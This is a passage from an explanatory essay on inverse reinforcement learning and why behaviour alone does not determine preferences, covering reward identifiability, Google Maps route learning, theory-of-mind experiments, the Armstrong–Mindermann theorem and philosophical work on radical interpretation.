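The method is more useful for longer sequences of choices, such as a drive across a city. Each route has a list of features, *f*, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the model gives each feature a weight, θ. The probability of a route is proportional to *e*<sup>θ·*f*</sup>, where θ·*f* is the weighted total of its features. The computer first guesses the weights and calculates how many left turns drivers would make on average under that guess. If real drivers make fewer, it lowers the weight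 on left turns. It adjusts the other weights in the same way and repeats the process until the predicted averages match the real ones.

The predicted probabilities depend on whether the formula applies to whole routes or to each turning. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Ziebart and colleagues' model applies the formula to whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. A model that applies it at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, and its probabilities change for the journey back. The drivers' preferences are the same in both directions, so an observer using the second model could mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference for certain routes.

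Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each. On average, 78.8% of the distance of the predicted route matched the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for the fastest route based on the speed of each road. Most of this accuracy could therefore be achieved by assuming that drivers want to arrive quickly. IRL added smaller preferences, such as how much drivers dislike each kind of turn.

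### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if an observer knew β and could watch someone indefinitely, many reward functions would fit that person's behaviour. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change a person's choices, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change them either if the person never makes mistakes. With Boltzmann rationality, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so the woman's purchases fit a reward difference of either 1.39 or 0.69, depending on β.

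A third kind of ambiguity, which Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada described in 1999, matters more. Give each state any number *h*(*s*) and change the rewards to

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*).

Suppose a person's reward function is changed to add a bonus for moving into a state and a penalty for taking any action there. After discounting, the two cancel, so the person behaves exactly as before. Researchers call this kind of change reward shaping.

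Shaping can turn one account of a person into a very different one. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the woman always has some cigarettes left the evening after she buys a packet. On one account, buying is worth 1.39 more to her than walking on, and she doesn't mind having cigarettes at home. On another, buying is worth 2.29 more, but she hates having them there, so any evening that begins with some left is worth 1 less. That loss comes a day after she buys, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the net advantage of buying is again 2.29 − 0.9 = 1.39.

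| | She doesn't mind having cigarettes at home | She hates having them there |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate value of buying | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| Cost the next evening | 0 | 1 |
| Evenings she buys, if the shop sells packets | 80% | 80% |
| Evenings she buys, if it sells only single cigarettes | 80% | 91% |

No record of her buying packets could distinguish these accounts. In the last row, she smokes a single cigarette on the spot, so she has none left the next day. The bonus and the cost then no longer cancel, and the accounts make different predictions.

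At the extreme, a reward function can merely restate the recorded choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the logarithm of each choice's probability is itself a reward that fits perfectly. For the woman, buying gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, and walking on gets ln 0.2, or −1.61. The difference is 1.39, as it should be, but these numbers add nothing to the shopkeeper's tally. The paper proves that they are still good enough to compare two policies by the person's own standards, as long as actions keep leading to the same results. If those results change, the numbers are not a reliable guide.

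One remedy is to fix the value of a reference action. Economists often assume that doing nothing (here, walking on) is worth zero in every state. This rules out the explanation that the woman hates having cigarettes at home, because walking on would then be worth −1 on an evening that began with some left. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If she does hate having them there, an economist who made this assumption would fit all her past purchases but predict 80% for single cigarettes instead of the correct 91%.

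### Learning from more than one environment

The alternative is to watch her in both situations. Proofs show that as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if actions lead to sufficiently different results in them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with an algorithm for choosing environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The algorithm first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then repeatedly picks the one where another demonstration would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

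This suits a laboratory that can alter the friction of an object or the road conditions in a driving simulator, but someone observing the woman would have to wait for the shop to change what it sells. The main results also assume that the observer knows β, though Villin and colleagues show that a wrong value adds an error that grows the further the person falls short of the assumed ideal.

Rewards that do transfer can be much more useful than a copy of someone's behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, a program that had learned to imitate good walking failed completely, while one that had recovered the reward worked out a new way to crawl. The second program had learned the purpose of walking, at least in the limited sense of a score for getting somewhere.

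If no further observations are possible, the observer can keep all the reward functions that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does least badly in the worst case. Suppose an observer knows only that the woman's β is either 1 or 2, and must estimate how much more buying is worth to her. The cautious answer is 1.04, halfway between 0.69 and 1.39, which is wrong by 0.35 in either case. Lazzati and Metelli find that the safest reward function to report may not fit the data. Their method also gives the worst-case error, so an observer who can't tolerate an error of 0.35 knows that more evidence is necessary.

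Watching several people can help too, even if none of them chooses well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each limit rules out some reward functions, so adding people can only narrow the set that remains. If people's behaviour varies enough, the set can shrink to reward functions under which the ideal behaviour is best, even if nobody came close to it. Kim and colleagues criticise standard methods because they tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Their own method avoids this only if someone supplies correct limits, which for a smoker would mean knowing roughly how bad her choices are before working out what she wants.

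### The same equations in economics

The structural models that economists use to predict the effects of a new tax solve almost the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and they are older. Rawat and Rust trace these models to work in the 1980s and show that they share their central equations with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. The two fields explain the randomness in people's choices differently.

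In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes and always takes the action with the highest value. That value is *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ε(*a*), where ε stands for everything that affects her but that the observer can't see, such as a headache or a lack of change. Her choices therefore look random to the observer, and if ε follows an extreme-value distribution, which is a bell-like curve, their probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann formula.

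The formula has two readings. On the economists' reading, the woman was right to walk by on those 20 evenings because of something nobody recorded. On Ramachandran and Amir's reading, she made 20 mistakes. Her purchases fit both, so a shopkeeper who only wants to predict her behaviour doesn't need to choose between them, but someone who wants to know what she values does. Each reading also implies that buying is the better option on an ordinary evening, so neither allows for the possibility that the 80 purchases were the mistakes.

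Both fields also have to assume something about beliefs, usually that people know the true probabilities of what will follow from their actions. Rawat and Rust give an example in which researchers could drop this assumption. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. Researchers can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could treat the reward as known and infer the players' beliefs about their chances, which they concluded were distorted. An observer of the woman can't take either her beliefs or her wishes for granted.

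Models with strong assumptions can still predict well in new conditions. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) estimated such a model from families in Mexico who were not receiving payments for keeping their children in school. According to Rawat and Rust, the model accurately predicted how behaviour would change in families who did receive the payments. This is better evidence for the model than a close fit to past choices.

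### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of IRL, which is recommending routes. Researchers at Google used 110 million trips that people made with the app's navigation on. They represented the world's roads as about 200 million states and described each stretch of road by features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Their largest model has 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

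One reason to learn rewards instead of a policy is that destinations vary. A policy for reaching the airport is of little use on a trip to the beach, but a driver's dislike of unpaved roads applies to both trips. Once the rewards are known, an ordinary search algorithm can find the best route between any two points.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. They compared the model with an existing system that chose fast routes but added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

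| Routes matched exactly | Fastest route | Hand-tuned penalties | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine cities | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The paper reports relative improvements over the hand-tuned system of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a less strict measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving. The people who built the hand-tuned system presumably had their own experience of bad roads, but for mopeds their penalties did no better than speed alone, and the records of what riders did were a better guide.

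Still, some of the learned rewards are clearly not preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large reward for that stretch. This was the right correction for recommending routes, but it made up for an error in the map and didn't show that drivers liked going through the gate. The researchers acknowledge that the model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

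They also found that the most accurate version allowed for many possible routes over the next ten steps, then assumed that the driver would take the best route from there. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing several nearby options and using a rough estimate for the rest of the journey. If so, a more realistic assumption about how people choose also improved the predictions.

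Preferences are easy to infer from driving routes in some respects. The app has the person's destination, the map shows nearly every option, and a left turn reliably leads to the road on the left. Few people also keep taking a route every day while wishing they could stop taking it.

### People as inverse planners

Some psychologists think that people understand each other by a kind of IRL, working backwards from actions to goals. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this with short animations of a figure moving around an obstacle towards one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a model that used Bayes' theorem and assumed that the figure usually took efficient routes but sometimes strayed. In their first experiment, the best version of the model allowed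 the figure to change goals along the way, and the model's ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average ratings.

The same researchers and Julian Jara-Ettinger (2017) added beliefs. In their animations, a student looks for lunch on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes park. There are only two parking spaces, and a building hides one of them. The student walks past the Korean truck, goes round the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other space and returns to the Korean truck.

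Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. The model gets the same answer by elimination. A student who liked Korean food best would probably have stopped at the first truck, and one who preferred Lebanese food would have stayed at the second. The detour makes sense only for someone who hoped to find the third. An observer who assumed that the student knew where every truck was could not explain the detour, because nobody would walk round a building to look for a truck they knew was absent. The model's ratings of the student's preferences again correlated with people's at above 0.9, and the correlation for beliefs was somewhat lower.

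The cost of walking is essential to this inference. If walking took no effort, the student might have gone round the building out of mild curiosity. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and others (2016) call the general idea the naive utility calculus. On their account, even young children assume that people weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost.

Two puppets can both easily reach some cookies and some crackers, and one takes a cookie and the other a cracker. Someone then puts the cookies on a high box, and both puppets take crackers. If one of them can't climb, it must be the one that likes cookies, because the other had no reason to try. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that five- and six-year-olds could make this kind of inference. The same reasoning applies to the woman. If she walks ten minutes to the petrol station when the shop is closed, cigarettes are worth at least that much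 effort to her. An observer who had only seen her buy them on her way home could not have known this.

These results show that a calculation involving no feelings can reproduce human judgements about what others want. For example, a computer that has never been hungry infers the same preferences from the student's detour as people do. This is evidence against the view that only something with human motives could make such judgements. It does not show that people do the same calculation, since they may use simulation instead.

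A model that agrees with people can also be wrong. The student is a cartoon, so the only facts about what the student wanted are the ones the designers chose. The strangers in Ickes's studies were poor judges of what a real person was thinking, and a model that perfectly reproduced their guesses would have been no more accurate.

The designers also built into the model the assumptions that the student wanted lunch, that there were three kinds to choose from, that walking is tiring, that nobody can see through a building, and that students act more or less sensibly. The people who took part already knew most of this. If the animation had shown the student hurrying past the Korean truck with a hand over their face, a viewer might have guessed that the student owed the cook money. The model could not have produced this explanation, because the only things it allowed a student to want were the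 three kinds of lunch.

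## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

The model used to interpret the student's search for lunch was based on the assumption that students act more or less sensibly. Every other method of inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how people choose, such as that they always take the best action or that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such an assumption, an observer could predict everything a person did and still know nothing about what the person wanted.

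### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy, π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including foresight, biases and lapses of attention.

In this setup, the observer already knows how the world responds to each action and knows the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations she has never met. Watching her for longer would teach it nothing. Its only remaining task is to infer *p* and *R* from π.

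The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces π from every reward function, including *R*.

Under this planner, the woman who passes the shop buys cigarettes on 80 evenings out of 100 whatever she wants. It fits her behaviour whether she loves smoking, hates it or cares only about collecting bottle tops. The planner is implausible, but it is consistent with everything she does.

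Other planners also fit, including a quite believable one, Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Under this planner, her purchases imply that buying is worth 1.39 more to her than walking on. If she instead sought the worst outcome, with the same random mistakes, the same purchases would imply that buying is worth 1.39 less.

The believable planner counts the pleasure of smoking in full but only half of the future harm. Let the pleasure be 3 and the harm *h*. At the moment she chooses, buying has to seem 1.39 better than walking on, so

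3 − *h*/2 = 1.39, which gives *h* ≈ 3.23.

With the harm counted in full, buying is worth 3 − 3.23 = −0.23. On this reading she would rather not smoke, and the 80 purchases are mistakes.

| How she chooses | Value of buying compared with walking on | Evenings she buys |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the best outcome, with random mistakes | 1.39 | 80% |
| Seeks the worst outcome, with random mistakes | −1.39 | 80% |
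| Counts only half of future harm, with random mistakes | −0.23 | 80% |
| Buys on 80% of evenings whatever she wants | anything | 80% |

The third row depends on the pleasure as well as the bias. If the pleasure is 2, the harm is 1.23 and buying is worth 0.77, so she would rather smoke after all. The value of buying changes sign at a pleasure of about 2.77. An observer that knew her exact bias would therefore still need to find out how much she enjoys a cigarette.

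Another thousand evenings of the same kind would fit every row equally well. A new kind of behaviour could rule out some planners. If the woman started walking home by a longer route to avoid the shop, this would be hard to explain with the first row but easy with the third, because she chooses her route when the pleasure and the harm are both still to come. But any explanation that fits the detour can be reversed and still fit, and the planner in the last row only has to include the detour. The ambiguities in the previous section were less serious, because an observer that knows how the woman chooses can learn whether she hates having cigarettes at home by watching her in a second environment. No number of environments is enough if the observer doesn't know how she chooses.

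Every row of the table predicts the same purchases, so a shopkeeper deciding how many packets to order can use any of them. The choice of row matters when someone acts on the smoker's behalf. A machine that did her shopping would add cigarettes to the basket if it believed the first row and leave them out if it believed the third.

Suppose this machine has only the information that her rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it orders a packet, she might value having one at −1 and not having one at 1, so its choice would be 2 worse than the alternative. Computer scientists call this shortfall regret, and 2 is the largest possible here. Not ordering a packet could lead to the same regret if her values are reversed. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret in the worst case to 1, half the maximum. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that in general no strategy can guarantee less than half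 the maximum regret. The machine learning conference NIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published the reviews. One reviewer thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the new contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong at first thought this rule might help here too. A planner that produces 80 purchases whatever the woman wants looks contrived, whereas "she likes cigarettes but worries about her health" sounds simple.

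Armstrong and Mindermann define "simple" using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They describe three "degenerate" explanations, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. We assume that the situation includes whatever differs between the evenings when she buys and those when she doesn't.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about her |
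|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never fails |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else, and never succeeds |

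All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Applying a planner to a reward function produces a policy, so a program for the simplest pair that fits her behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce her policy. A few more turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example "give 1 to whatever the policy does". If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 200 in total, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

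Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which the instructions are short. They also prove, on the same condition, that reversing the signs of both planner and reward function hardly changes the complexity. So if a sensible explanation fits her behaviour, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and pursues it backwards, as in the second row of the first table. The extra minus signs don't count against it, because engineers often write programs that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and then the signs start out the other way round.

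The remaining step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would accept as a fair account of someone's wishes and weaknesses is clearly more complex than the simplest pairs. If this sensible explanation takes 1,010,000 bits, an observer who prefers simple explanations will pick a degenerate one. But if it is itself the simplest, at exactly a million bits, the same observer will prefer it to all three degenerate explanations.

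Their main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to state how strong this effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because two of them imply that she makes no mistakes and the third implies that everything she does is a mistake.

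They add that behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of it reflect bias and which reflect preference. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the line between bias and preference depends on who draws it, a sensible explanation of behaviour also contains information about that person. People have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

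These arguments are weaker than they look. A sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest available, because a brain is complicated and so is any program that reproduces its behaviour. If desires and biases actually produce what people do, the shortest program might well describe them, and even the degenerate pairs would then contain that description. Physicists also lack a complete theory, but few conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. One NIPS reviewer said the draft made a strong assumption about biases without justifying it, but found the assumption convincing after Armstrong and Mindermann explained it.

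The comparison with physics is less damaging to the argument about reversed signs. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but this does no harm because an engineer could use either theory to build the same satellite. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, yet lead a helper to do opposite things. A commenter on the post gives two examples. A machine might decide that people drink coffee by mistake and would rather drink less. It might also decide that people want heroin, since those who try it tend to go back for more, and that avoiding it is a mistake.

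Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The degenerate pairs do well on these too. The pair with zero reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself, and the other two can run faster if the planner can read the reward function's program.

### Older versions of the problem

Philosophers had reached similar conclusions about language. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working out an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone. Someone says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to match. Quine argued that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation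 and Radical Interpretation*, this means there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

Quine's argument applies to the woman's remark, "I want to quit". An observer starting from nothing has to interpret the remark too, so it cannot settle which row of the table is correct. The remark is part of her behaviour, and the theorem already covers it. A planner that seeks the worst outcome might also make her say the opposite of what she wants.

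Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. If a man says "It's raining" when it is dry, he may have a false belief or he may be using the words in an unusual way. An interpreter who knew either his belief or his meaning could work out the other, but the interpreter starts with neither. Inferring a planner and a reward function from behaviour poses much the same problem, and Davidson himself compared interpretation with theories that infer beliefs and desires from choices. His solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that people are mostly consistent and, in the interpreter's view, mostly right about the world. He thought an interpreter had to assume this to interpret anyone at all, and could not discover it by observation.

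McGinn disagrees in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed that most beliefs were true, sceptical worries about whether we know anything of the external world could not arise, and plainly they do. He would start with what people perceive and work out their beliefs and meanings from that. An observer using this approach might learn that the woman has seen that the shop is open, but would still not know whether she wants to go in.

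In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity", under which an interpreter should prefer the account that makes the connections between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. This lets the interpreter attribute more mistakes to the person than the principle of charity does. If the woman says that one more packet will make no difference, Grandy's interpreter can take her to be wrong in the way that anyone who badly wanted a cigarette might be, whereas a charitable interpreter looks for a sense in which she is right. But the standard is the interpreter's own mind, so the principle is little help to an observer that has never wanted anything.

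*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) poses the version of the problem closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Lewis imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He wanted to know what makes one answer correct, rather than to propose a method for finding out about real people.

Davidson had also wanted the interpreter to find that people love what is good by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis's more detailed account of desires has a version of charity which requires that Karl want what he ought to want by our standards, or what we would have wanted in his place. More exactly, some common set of basic values should lead to roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects desires,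 and Karl may have learned to like raw eel. A second constraint, which Lewis calls rationalisation, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Together these constraints would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since a person who walks into a shop would have no reason to do so if he wanted nothing, and would have reason not to if he always wanted to do something else.

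Rationalisation favours the view that the woman wants the cigarettes, because she usually buys them, but Charity probably favours the view that she would rather be healthy, because most interpreters would. Lewis requires only that an interpretation fit his principles "for the most part, more or less", and he does not say how to weigh one against another.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis revised the problem so that the observer interprets Karl's whole kind and not just Karl. He compared this to interpreting a faulty pocket calculator. We know what its memory is supposed to contain because we know how that model normally works, though we couldn't tell from the faulty one alone. An observer might likewise count something in the woman as a craving because of what such states usually do in people, even if it did something unusual in her. This helps with odd individuals,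 but one can reverse the signs for a whole species as easily as for one person. Lewis also accepted that several interpretations might tie for best, and he thought that where they conflict, there is no fact about which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann study a narrower problem than these philosophers do, leaving out meaning and treating beliefs as part of the planner. This lets them prove a result for every possible reward function and define simplicity precisely enough to test the usual remedy, which is to prefer the simplest explanation.

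### Objections to the theorem

Some critics compare values to the files on a computer disk. A physicist could simulate every atom in the computer without mentioning files, and could assign the atoms to imaginary files in countless ways. Computers still have files, because "file" is a useful summary of what the machine does. Perhaps "she wants to quit" is a useful summary of what the woman does in the same way.

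That seems right, but it agrees with the theorem more than it contradicts it. People can say which patterns on a disk are files because they have a rule for it, such as that a file is whatever appears in the file viewer. A comparable rule for values might be that people's actions usually serve their values better than most other actions would, which is sensible but is also an assumption about the planner.

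A more technical objection is that complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claims about simplicity are false in some languages, such as one designed so that the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and everything else is enormously long. Switching between two given languages changes an explanation's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. They answer that the claims hold in any "reasonable" language, though they say that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. The language with the symbol 0 doesn't help an observer, because designing it requires already knowing the sensible explanation. A harder case would be a language in which words such as "temptation" and "regret" happened to be short, because the ordinary explanation of the woman might then be short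 too. Someone would still have had to choose that language, and the first theorem would still hold, since it does not involve simplicity.

Many people find it more natural to object that the woman knows what she wants, so a complete model of her brain must contain the answer. The theorem does not exclude this, because it concerns behaviour, and two brains can produce the same behaviour in different ways. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker, and Bob is betting as if his is stronger. Alice stays in. She may want the money and be judging by her cards, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and be judging by his confidence. Examining the procedure she follows would show which information she used.

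However, this works only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob. A brain has no labels like those programmers give the parts of a program. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of a simple agent in which observations feed into knowledge and preferences, which together produce actions. With the labels erased, one could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would be just as good. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the same difficulty for computers, where a machine's state is usually not enough to show exactly what it values. The woman's own knowledge is evidence, but an observer can use it only by finding it in her brain or trusting what she says. People's reports about their values also change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

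An agent's preferences can be ambiguous even when none of its parts are hidden. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing the first of two buttons until somebody presses a switch, after which the agent presses the second button instead. It may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to stop. It may want to press the second, and the switch allows it to. Or the switch may change what it wants. The agent's complete program is only a few lines long, and it is consistent with all three interpretations. Much the same question comes up when an advertising campaign turns a non-smoker into a smoker.

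### How much a weak assumption achieves

The observer might need to assume only that people are slightly better than random at getting what they want. A commenter on Armstrong's post recalls picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. Under this assumption, that choice is evidence against a reward function on which he would rather have been stabbed. Many such examples should eliminate most of the absurd explanations, and machine learning might do the rest of the inference.

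Armstrong agrees that each example rules out a great many reward functions. But there are so many to begin with that he doubts the remaining ones will be safe to act on. He asked the commenter to write out all the assumptions, which he expected to be harder than it sounds.

The woman's case suggests that both are right. Assuming that people do better than chance rules out the second row of the first table, because a person who always sought the worst outcome would not live long. It also rules out the bottle tops. But someone who counts only half of future harm still does far better than chance over a lifetime, so the assumption does not settle the choice between the first and third rows, which was the only difficult question.

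An observer can infer much more with a more specific assumption about how people choose. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* concerns people who compare two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. If they judge each stretch by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions, an observer with unlimited comparisons can identify the reward function. Researchers more often assume that people add up the rewards along each stretch, which the paper argues is wrong. An observer who makes the wrong assumption may therefore confidently learn the wrong rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) test whether people can instead be influenced to express their preferences in a way that fits the observer's assumption.

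Engineers can also add assumptions without noticing. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* uses the example of a company that wants to filter out clickbait, articles that people click on but would not really want to read. If the filter removes a good article, a programmer may call this a bug and fix it, although no record of clicks shows that the removal was a mistake. The programmer is relying on their own judgement of what readers want, which works as long as the readers are similar enough to the programmer.

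How many assumptions an observer needs is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic case and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, a machine can learn the difference between biases and preferences from a few labelled examples, then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are so entangled that the machine goes wrong on cases the labels don't cover, however intelligent it is. The effect of the social security numbers illustrates this entanglement. Armstrong thinks it has almost the same form as a matter of taste, and differs more from some other biases than from a liking for chocolate.

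### Facts or interpretations

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong also concludes that "she would rather not smoke" is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, rather than a fact about the woman. It feels like a fact because nearly everyone adopts the same interpretation by instinct. He takes the idea from Dennett's intentional stance, but uses it to find out what would satisfy people, whereas Dennett used it to predict what they will do. Armstrong thinks that a machine with all the world's video and all of social science could predict people perfectly and still decide that they are fully rational, and that the machine "would not be wrong".

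A commenter called Veedrac replies that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this has the facts wrong. He compares preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can run upwards or downwards, and neither is simpler. On the scale Anders Celsius proposed in 1742, water boiled at 0 and froze at 100. But this shows only that the numbers are arbitrary, because some things really are hotter than others whichever way the scale runs.

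The comparison is good, but it also shows what the observer is missing. Celsius's readers could tell which end of his scale was hot by putting a hand in the water. An observer that knows only the woman's behaviour has no similar way to check which end of her scale is good. Veedrac thinks there is a way, because we know that some mental states are good and others bad, and a sufficiently intelligent observer could learn this too. If so, facts about feelings rather than behaviour would rule out the reversed explanation, which is compatible with the theorem. Armstrong answers that people can find out what they want through introspection and empathy, and that this is enough for human purposes, but he denies that an observer without those abilities would have to describe us in the same way.

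Veedrac's example is easy because nearly everything about a person in agony supports the same conclusion about what they want. The woman's craving and her regret are both real, and an observer could know all about each without learning which better reflects what she wants. The commenter who made the sandwich suggests that if a person isn't made of a planner and a reward function, no division into the two is true, though some are more useful than others. Lewis's view allows for both cases. If the woman prefers health to agony on every good interpretation, then she does prefer it. If the good interpretations differ about the cigarettes, there may be no fact about whether she would rather smoke, in which case any preference an observer reported would be invented.

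The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Yet people agree fairly well about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour.

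## Where the missing assumptions can come from

Armstrong thinks people share these assumptions because they evolved similar built-in ways of interpreting behaviour. He divides this ability into two parts. One infers what somebody wants from what they have done, and the other uses that inference to predict what they will do next. He thinks both parts vary little from person to person because natural selection reuses what works.

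People also apply the machinery to themselves. If a friend concludes that the woman who buys cigarettes wants to stop but gives in to craving, she will probably agree, because she interprets herself in much the same way, with some extra information about her own thoughts. On Armstrong's account, her agreement may show only that they both made the same assumptions, not that the friend discovered what she wants. The friend's successful predictions don't prove the conclusion either, because the machinery's two parts evolved together and would work well together even if a different account of her wishes fitted her behaviour equally well.

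This explanation has to allow for how often people are wrong about each other. Ickes's strangers, for example, were wrong about most of what the other person was thinking. Armstrong accepts that people overrate their ability to read each other, but points out that they agree on a great deal that seems too obvious to mention. Nearly everyone concludes that someone who is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches is angry and means harm. The shared machinery may rule out absurd interpretations but leave the difficult ones open. That would explain why nobody thinks the woman cares only about bottle tops, while people might well disagree about whether she would rather smoke.

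Culture also supplies some of the assumptions. In a 1984 study, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans typically explained actions by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. An American might say that the woman has little willpower, and an Indian that she passes a shop on her way home. Both could still agree that she wants to quit, so Miller's result does not refute Armstrong. But someone who blames the shop has less reason to think the purchases show what she wants.

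The same machinery may also explain why people attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argues that weakening this machinery would reduce these mistakes but cause more mistakes about humans. He concludes that it is a product of human evolution and does not follow from pure logic. A commenter replies that people can switch off their social emotions and still recognise motives. A prison guard who feels nothing for the prisoners can see that one is trying to escape. This suggests that an observer could recognise motives without sympathy, although the guard, unlike a machine, has presumably experienced wanting to leave a place.

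### An alien anthropologist

Armstrong imagines an alien studying humans to show how an observer without this machinery could go wrong. The alien notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when they are emotional and when they are calm. Among its own species, public and emotional speech is the sincere kind, so it assumes the same about humans.

The alien finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they obey them, so their behaviour fits the praise better than the mockery. Some people calmly write that strong emotion is authentic, and the alien takes this as an admission.

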